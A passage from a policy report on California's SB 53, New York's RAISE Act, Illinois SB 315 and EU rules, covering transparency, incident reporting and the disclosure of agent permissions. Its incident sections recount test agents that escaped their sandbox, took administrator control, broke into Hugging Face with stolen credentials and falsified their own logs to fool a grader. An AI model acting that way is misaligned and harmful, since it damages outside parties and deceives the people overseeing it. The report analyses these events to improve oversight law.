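One part of the definition gives developers a reason to examine approval rules. It covers cyberattacks, and crimes such as theft and extortion, that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight". A developer would struggle to assess that risk without estimating how often people supervise its agents, and Anthropic, for example, has data on this. But the law requires only a summary of the assessment, so the estimate could stay private.

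Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could reasonably hide the details of a safeguard on these grounds, but it would be much harder to justify hiding that an agent can make payments.

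The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company it could apply to. Only California's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish a transparency report faces no fine under it.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after complaining that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It replaced most of the original text with text from California's law, though *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that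 some differences remain.

Two of those differences could matter for permissions. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten framework topics, while New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer that limits its models' tools as a safety measure would find it harder to omit those limits from its framework in New York.

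The more important difference is that New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. In principle, the office could ask OpenAI how many dots have a mailbox connected, without waiting for a new law. OpenAI could object that connected mailboxes have little to do with catastrophic risk, the Act's main concern, and that any new requirement must fit the Act's purpose. The office would have a better case for asking about agents that can run code on live systems, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks.

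New York will also keep a public list of large frontier developers. Each developer must file a statement listing its names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. Like Senator Warner's proposed register, the list will identify companies but not describe what their agents can do.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It largely repeats the other two laws but adds a yearly independent audit, which *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says no other American jurisdiction requires. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The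 act also calls for machine-readable risk summaries in transparency reports, which would make it easier to compare developers.

The audit tests whether the developer complied with the law's transparency section and its own framework. An auditor who can see everything could, in theory, learn a great deal about agents' access, but has reason to check it only if the framework covers permissions, for example if the developer commits to letting no agent move money without human approval.

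| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Room to ask for more | Very little | Yes, through new rules | Some, through the yearly disclosure statement |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
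| Duty to disclose permissions | None | None | None |

The penalties in the last column come from the version of SB 315 that the Illinois legislature passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers release the same models everywhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and points to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. These frameworks leave out agent permissions.

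### Europe's code of practice

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI Act applies extra scrutiny to models trained with 10^25 operations, and that the European Commission can add models trained with less computation case by case. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act.

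A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework, much as in California, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must describe the model's "affordances", meaning roughly what its circumstances let it do. The code also lists a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight among the things that can create risk. These provisions come much closer to covering permissions than anything in the American laws, because a developer that followed the code carefully would have to consider what its model can act on as well as how capable it is.

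The public may learn little, however, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The reports also describe a model's access in general terms, so the AI Office might learn that a model can use a browser and a command line, but not that a particular hospital has connected it to patient records.

### The reasoning behind these laws

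SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as an attempt to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law trusts developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims.

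*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The argument for gathering evidence before writing rules is also a good argument for disclosing permissions, because policymakers don't know how many agents can spend money or change live systems. A test can show that a model is able to carry out a cyberattack, but the risk also depends on how many copies of the model have access to something worth attacking and how closely people supervise them.

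Singer and colleagues list several choices that California faces early on, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI, to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. (Two of the study's writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers: one to the state office that receives SB 53 reports and one to Anthropic.)

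The most relevant choice for agents is how detailed frameworks should be. California could encourage developers to state which tools their models get by default and which actions always need a person's approval. It would have to rely largely on persuasion, because SB 53 gives no agency a general power to add to the ten topics that frameworks must cover. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the main definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

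The law also relies more on developers' own statements than on verification. A developer has to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it could apparently comply by reporting that none were. That leaves much of the checking to journalists and watchdogs who read the published documents.

### Can outsiders check a published commitment?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. Its complaints illustrate what outsiders can check.

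The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that it was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

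OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgment, though it said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

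The second complaint came in September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. It committed the company to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning each risk a tier from one to three (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

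OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said its Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document, it said, explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The second complaint looks stronger. SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework. OpenAI's report should therefore have summarised its assessment of loss of control, unless OpenAI never did one, in which case it seems to have broken its own commitment. OpenAI's best answer is that its other evaluations covered the same risk, which outsiders can't easily confirm or rule out. California's attorney general has not publicly settled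 either dispute. After the first complaint, the office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

The two cases suggest that outsiders can check whether a document contains a promised item, but struggle to check commitments that depend on something only the developer can measure, such as long-range autonomy. Many commitments about permissions would be easy to check by comparison. If OpenAI's framework said that users must always carry out bank transfers themselves, anyone with a subscription could try to get a dot to make one. A single successful transfer would prove that the block doesn't always hold, although a failed attempt wouldn't prove that it does.

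A developer could make such a promise today, and once it appeared in the company's framework, breaking it would violate California law. But companies choose their own commitments, as Midas founder Tyler Johnston points out in Nolan and Forlini's article. A specific promise creates far more legal risk than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer would advise OpenAI to leave its statement about bank transfers on its help page and out of its framework.

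### Federal proposals

Congress is considering several bills that would add disclosure duties. In September, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican Senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties similar to California's and New York's. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it would also set up a system of independent auditors under a federal AI centre funded at $100 million a year.

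Three other proposals, none of them law, focus more on testing and approval. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could presumably ask what tools the model will have. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be well placed to see what the companies' own agents can access, though customers' agents would be harder to observe.

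The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. This would give developers a strong reason to record what a user had allowed an agent to do, but it wouldn't require them to disclose it.

A federal law could help companies avoid having to satisfy different rules in every state. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), warns of this as a "50-state tollbooth problem". So far the three frontier laws are similar enough to limit the burden. But if New York, Illinois and California each defined "can spend money" differently, developers would have to count the same agents three ways, and nobody could add up the results.

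### Are developers the right people to ask?

All these laws place their duties on the companies that develop models, but deployers grant the permissions. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class, and the same is true of the California and Illinois laws. Disclosures about a model at release therefore don't cover what people connect to it afterwards, such as their mailboxes.

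There are still good practical reasons to start with developers. Millions of people and companies use agents, too many for a state office to collect a form from each. A few developers supply most of the models, and for products such as dots and Claude Code they also set the defaults, design the approval rules and keep many of the records. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code show that a developer can report how users set their approval rules without identifying anyone.

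This argument works better if the law regulates the company as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI, much as financial regulators supervise banks and insurers, because rules based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date. Such a regulator could ask OpenAI about its agent products as well as its models, and ask again when a product changes. SB 53 already partly uses revenue to determine which large companies it covers, but its transparency reports are still tied to model releases.

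Developers know much less about agents that other companies build on their models. If a bank's agent orders a trade, the bank knows whether it went through even when the developer doesn't, and the bank's regulator could find out by asking. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers shouldn't have to do it alone. For permissions, this is clearly right in industries such as banking, where a supervisor already examines companies' computer systems. Sector regulation helps less with a building firm that uses one purchasing agent, because the firm has no such supervisor and its vendor probably falls outside the frontier laws too.

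## When must a company report what an agent did?

California requires a developer to report what its agent did only when the event fits one of four narrow categories, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials concluded that the event fell below the reporting threshold. The public still learned a great deal about it, mainly because the companies chose to publish details.

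### Four categories and four facts

SB 53's reporting duty covers all frontier developers, including those too small for its heavier publication duties. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
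3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's law will allow 72 hours.

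A report to California must include only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A developer could cover these in one paragraph without mentioning the agent's permissions. The developer may send more information later but doesn't have to.

The public can't request these reports under California's public records law. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor an annual summary with anonymised totals. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

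The duty doesn't cover companies that only deploy agents, so a building firm wouldn't have to tell the state if its purchasing agent spent $40,000 instead of $5,000.

### From the first warnings to the public reports

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, but they inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them pass the test.

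The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents got internet access they weren't supposed to have, and an internal team noticed some of it | A team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to a cyber evaluation; on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop | OpenAI's responders |
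| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI's responders |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which cut off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | The public |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach | Both companies |
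| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | The public |
| August 10 | California legislators questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and state officials | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports | The public |

OpenAI was slow to connect its agents to the breach but made its disclosure quickly once it had. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible.

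Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

The first public account was also incomplete. In its July 21 notice, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later, the company clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It first disclosed the agents' improvised message board on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging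 Face* (2026).

### Does the break-in fit the definition?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) is an early analysis of this question and the most careful public one. It notes that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does, so the answer matters beyond California.

The first and third categories do not apply because nobody was physically injured. The second comes closer because the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists as kinds of catastrophic risk, but the harm was far below the scale the definition requires.

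That leaves the fourth category, which has several conditions that must all hold.

**Deception against the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to solve their task. The public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, considerably strengthens the evidence of deception. They found that agents had researched ways to falsify or delete records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified entries. All the successful falsification they found was small in scale and easy to spot, and it seems to have been experimental.

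It is less clear whether the agents were trying to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". They wanted to fool the software that scored their test, because they believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built that check. The attempt could still count, because the statute's wording doesn't clearly require the deception to succeed.

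One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocuous description. This was plainly deceptive, but it wouldn't count because the agent was deceiving Hugging Face, not the developer.

**The deceptive behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability on set tasks and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, didn't plan for an attack on a real company. The exclusion applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates it in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

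Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial harm, and most improvements in a model's abilities arguably increase risk to some degree.

OpenAI's descriptions provide some evidence on the other side. In July it called the event "unprecedented", and in August it called the agents' abilities a "critical shift in the security landscape". But it also attributed the incident to a rare combination of impossible test tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. A lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably argue that such an unusual event shows little about the risk from its models in general.

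The evidence available in August supports a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report the incident, though that argument is far from certain to succeed. This uncertainty is a serious defect in the law. Before reporting, a developer has to decide whether an event shows deception and increased risk, but often nobody can judge either without the information a report should provide.

### The state's answer

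The emergency services office reached a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, said this at the August 10 hearing after Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the office had received any reports through its portal. He didn't directly answer her question, but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

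Snow didn't say which condition the incident had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan then asked a question that covered computing power, spending, deaths and injuries, and a billion dollars in damage, but neither of them mentioned deception in that exchange. The hearing also took place 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings on falsified records. The office may have had private information, but the public can't tell whether it considered the fourth category carefully.

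An office spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is sensible, since a law about catastrophic AI risk would have little reason to require a report if an OpenAI employee lost a laptop. But in this incident, the company's own models were doing the hacking, and a regulator of those models would want to know about such an event.

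California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches when they are hacked, as KQED notes, but a company has no equivalent duty to tell the public when its agents hack someone else.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined a safety incident more broadly, as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in specified ways. These included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is probably right about the conduct, but OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

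### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI invited staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Three people spent six days at its offices with access to about 1,300 agent transcripts and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. This was much more access than anyone could have obtained under SB 53, and their 91-page report is the best public evidence on how the agents behaved.

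OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13. That period excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until July 19. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later.

The investigators also agreed not to assess:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- the extent of the security compromise;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its response;
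- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern;
- how training had produced it.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, though staff answered their questions and supplied more data when asked. There were too many long transcripts to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They acknowledge that it made mistakes and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

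OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except its general scope and terms. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

The investigators' terms left open what OpenAI knew and when. That question matters most for a reporting law, because the deadline runs from discovery. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the investigators "did a good job" but that they said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. Someone with legal powers would have to examine those failures.

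Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. He could test the argument about deception by suing for penalties under SB 53, even though the emergency services office decided no report was needed. Members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail," according to Mission Local.

### Other companies looked and found incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The organisations had names very similar to those in the test prompts. An outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said it had no access. Kyla Guru, an Anthropic policy manager, told the August hearing that Claude hadn't escaped from a closed environment.

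One of the models involved wasn't a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but doesn't require it. Even if California lowered the threshold for harm, some break-ins could still go unreported because the model was trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model. Guru asked whether the computing threshold should be lowered too.

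Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed that its systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to the Mission Local article, SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents.

Three cases in 141,000 logs is a rate of about one in 47,000. But an agent has little opportunity to break into another company during a test with no internet connection, so it would be more useful to divide by the number of runs in which an agent could reach outside systems. Anthropic's testimony didn't give that number. A company that hasn't searched its logs can't calculate either rate.

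### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

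Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, warns in the article that these rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't easily afford the staff and technology to comply. This would be a serious problem if California extended the rules to start-ups. It is less worrying while SB 53 covers only developers that train models with enormous amounts of computing power, since a company that can pay for that training can probably afford to monitor the results.

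The reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it has no effect if nobody is looking for incidents. OpenAI's proposal would help with this, but monitoring alone wouldn't make another Hugging Face incident reportable. California would also need to change what counts as a critical safety incident.

Newsom has since signed two bills on independent audits, one creating a framework for assessing AI systems and the other a state registry of auditors. Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes no change to the incident definition. An auditor might notice an unreported event, but that wouldn't make the event reportable.

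The state's yearly review of SB 53 is also an awkward route for changing the definition of an incident. The form on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites comments on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who and what the law covers. Anyone who wants a broader incident definition would have to suggest it in the form's optional box.

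### Europe's duties and voluntary databases

The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of harms and sets no billion-dollar minimum. Serious incidents under the Act include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act's standard deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days, with shorter deadlines for deaths and infrastructure failures. A company using such a system must also tell the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. The Act would therefore cover some deployers, unlike the American frontier laws, but a purchasing agent would usually not count as high-risk.

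Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice gives more specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It calls for reports to cover the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause and relevant patterns such as near misses. These reports would be much more useful than reports limited to California's four items.

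The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the code's deadline would have been July 25. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those placed on the EU market, and OpenAI had never released the prototype that ran about 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most of the rest, had been released, but OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than the customer version had. OpenAI could therefore have argued that most of the incident was outside the rules. Reports to the AI Office are generally confidential, so the public might not know whether OpenAI had filed one.

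By contrast, anyone can search the voluntary databases, which cover deployers and small companies as well as frontier developers. The AI Incident Database collects cases mainly from public reporting, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically gathers news stories. The OECD monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm.

But these databases can include only incidents that have been made public. A database built from news reports could have included the Hugging Face breach from July 16, but not the warning signs in May. A rise in recorded incidents may reflect more press coverage, more agents or more honest reporting by companies. Researchers can't tell which without exposure figures.

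The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. This proposal falls between a public database and a legal filing. The logs would preserve evidence of small failures that journalists never hear about, but outsiders would still need a way to check that companies kept them.

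### Would a lower threshold have helped?

A different trigger could have produced a report well before the attack on Hugging Face, but the deadline matters as much as the trigger. The examples below show how three possible triggers would have worked with SB 53's 15-day deadline.

| Trigger | When someone at OpenAI knew | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets internet access it was denied | Around May 26 | Around June 10 |
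| Agents take administrator control of an internal system | July 5 | July 20 |
| Agents break into another company | July 20 | August 4 |

Only the first report would have been due before the agents compromised Hugging Face on July 11. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the second would also have been due by then, on July 8, only three days before the compromise.

Even a timely report might not have prevented the attack. A state official who received it on July 8 would have had three days to understand a highly technical problem and persuade OpenAI to stop, and SB 53 doesn't give the emergency services office power to halt a test. The more immediate benefit might have been inside OpenAI, where preparing a legal filing would probably have forced someone senior to ask why agents meant to be isolated were leaving one another messages.

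#### Too many reports

If California required a report every time an agent tried to get around a restriction, the office would receive more reports than it could read. An OpenAI witness at the hearing said investigators were working through billions of agent actions from this incident alone. Many attempts also fail harmlessly or share a cause with others.

Reports of distinct incidents would be much more manageable. Anthropic's search found three cases, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A state office could read dozens of short reports a year. Companies could report repeated attempts as a quarterly total and file a separate report each time an agent gains access to an outside system, takes administrator control or falsifies its records.

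Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a broad category for simple reports and a narrower one for more demanding disclosures. They would accept a brief notice during an emergency, followed by a fuller account once the company had dealt with it. They propose judging events by how much they would change the government's or public's understanding of the risks. This test suits the purpose of reporting well, but a compliance officer would struggle to apply it under time pressure. Specific triggers, which a regulator could update, would be easier to follow.

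#### Legal exposure

A company that reports a break-in by its agents gives the state a written admission that could lead to lawsuits, penalties or a criminal investigation. The risk is greater if the company must describe warnings it ignored. SB 53's confidentiality rules reduce this risk a little, but the emergency services office can share reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies.

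Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots to report safety problems, and US aviation regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI developers could receive similar protection for near misses that harmed nobody. It would be much harder to justify for an actual break-in, because reporting the incident shouldn't shield OpenAI from a compensation claim by Hugging Face.

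Independent investigators face a milder version of the same problem. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Mandatory investigations would reduce this pressure because a company couldn't decline the next one.

#### The incentive not to look

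Lower reporting thresholds could also penalize careful companies. Anthropic found its three cases because it searched for them. If every discovery required a filing and could lead to a lawsuit, a less scrupulous developer might keep fewer logs or never search old ones.

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by assessing less. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would serve a similar purpose. Companies should also report how many runs they searched and what they searched for. Readers could then distinguish a company that found no incidents in a million relevant runs from one that found none because it hadn't checked.

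Of these three problems, the incentive not to look seems the hardest to fix. A regulator can group excess reports or limit how prosecutors may use them, but it can't easily tell when a company hasn't looked. A broader reporting duty without a monitoring duty might even make the public record worse.

### What the report should have said about permissions

None of the four items California requires would have revealed how the agents' actual access came to differ so much from what OpenAI intended. OpenAI's voluntary notice revealed some of this, and the August reports far more.

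| Fact about access | In the July 21 notice | In the August reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intended access | Software packages, through an internal service | The same for some tasks; others also had limited web access |
| Credentials OpenAI issued | Not mentioned | One credential for the package service, shared across many workloads |
| Safeguards turned off | Filters against risky cyber activity | Those filters, and the automatic review used in OpenAI's products |
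| Credentials agents found | "Stolen credentials", with no number | 14 Hugging Face user credentials, followed by production credentials |
| Access agents gained | Hugging Face's production database | Code running on 41 production workers, and four private code repositories |
| Agents involved | Not given | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| When OpenAI withdrew access | Not given | In stages, mostly from July 20 |

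OpenAI issued the shared credential so that agents could get software packages. In May, agents also used it to leave messages for one another, without having to exploit any security flaw. An inventory that listed the permission as "install software" would have described what OpenAI intended but not what else agents could do with it.

An ideal report would therefore have separated what OpenAI meant to allow, what its credentials technically allowed, and what agents reached with credentials they found. It would have named each model and stated whether anyone had to approve the agents' actions. It would have recorded when OpenAI first learned that the agents had exceeded their intended access, who decided to let testing continue, and when each credential stopped working. The state could receive these facts confidentially, without a public description of the security flaws.

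The report would also need to state how many agents had both an impossible task and access to the shared service, so that an investigator could estimate how often such agents join an attack like this one. Neither August report gives that number. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so at most a few percent joined the attack, but the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with tasks that were accidentally impossible.

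## What must companies report about AI they use only internally?

Companies have to report very little. Under California's law, the largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. The law sets no minimum contents for the summary, and the public can't read it. Much of the public information about what these models can access comes from documents that developers, especially OpenAI, chose to publish.

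### Why internal use is a separate problem

Developers usually use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, and some models are never released. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Customers and website owners often notice when a public agent misbehaves, but they may not know that an internal model exists.

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling research models more tightly than released ones. Research models haven't finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes run much larger set-ups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And during training,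 models take huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually.

Companies have also tied many of their safeguards to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "high" capabilities before releasing it. For models that reached the "critical" level, the requirement also applied during development. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

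Testing before internal use doesn't catch everything either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had added safeguards.

Internal agents also have different permissions. An agent with access to a customer's mailbox can harm that customer and the people they write to, while an agent that can edit a developer's training code could affect the next model and therefore everyone who uses it.

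### What California's clause covers

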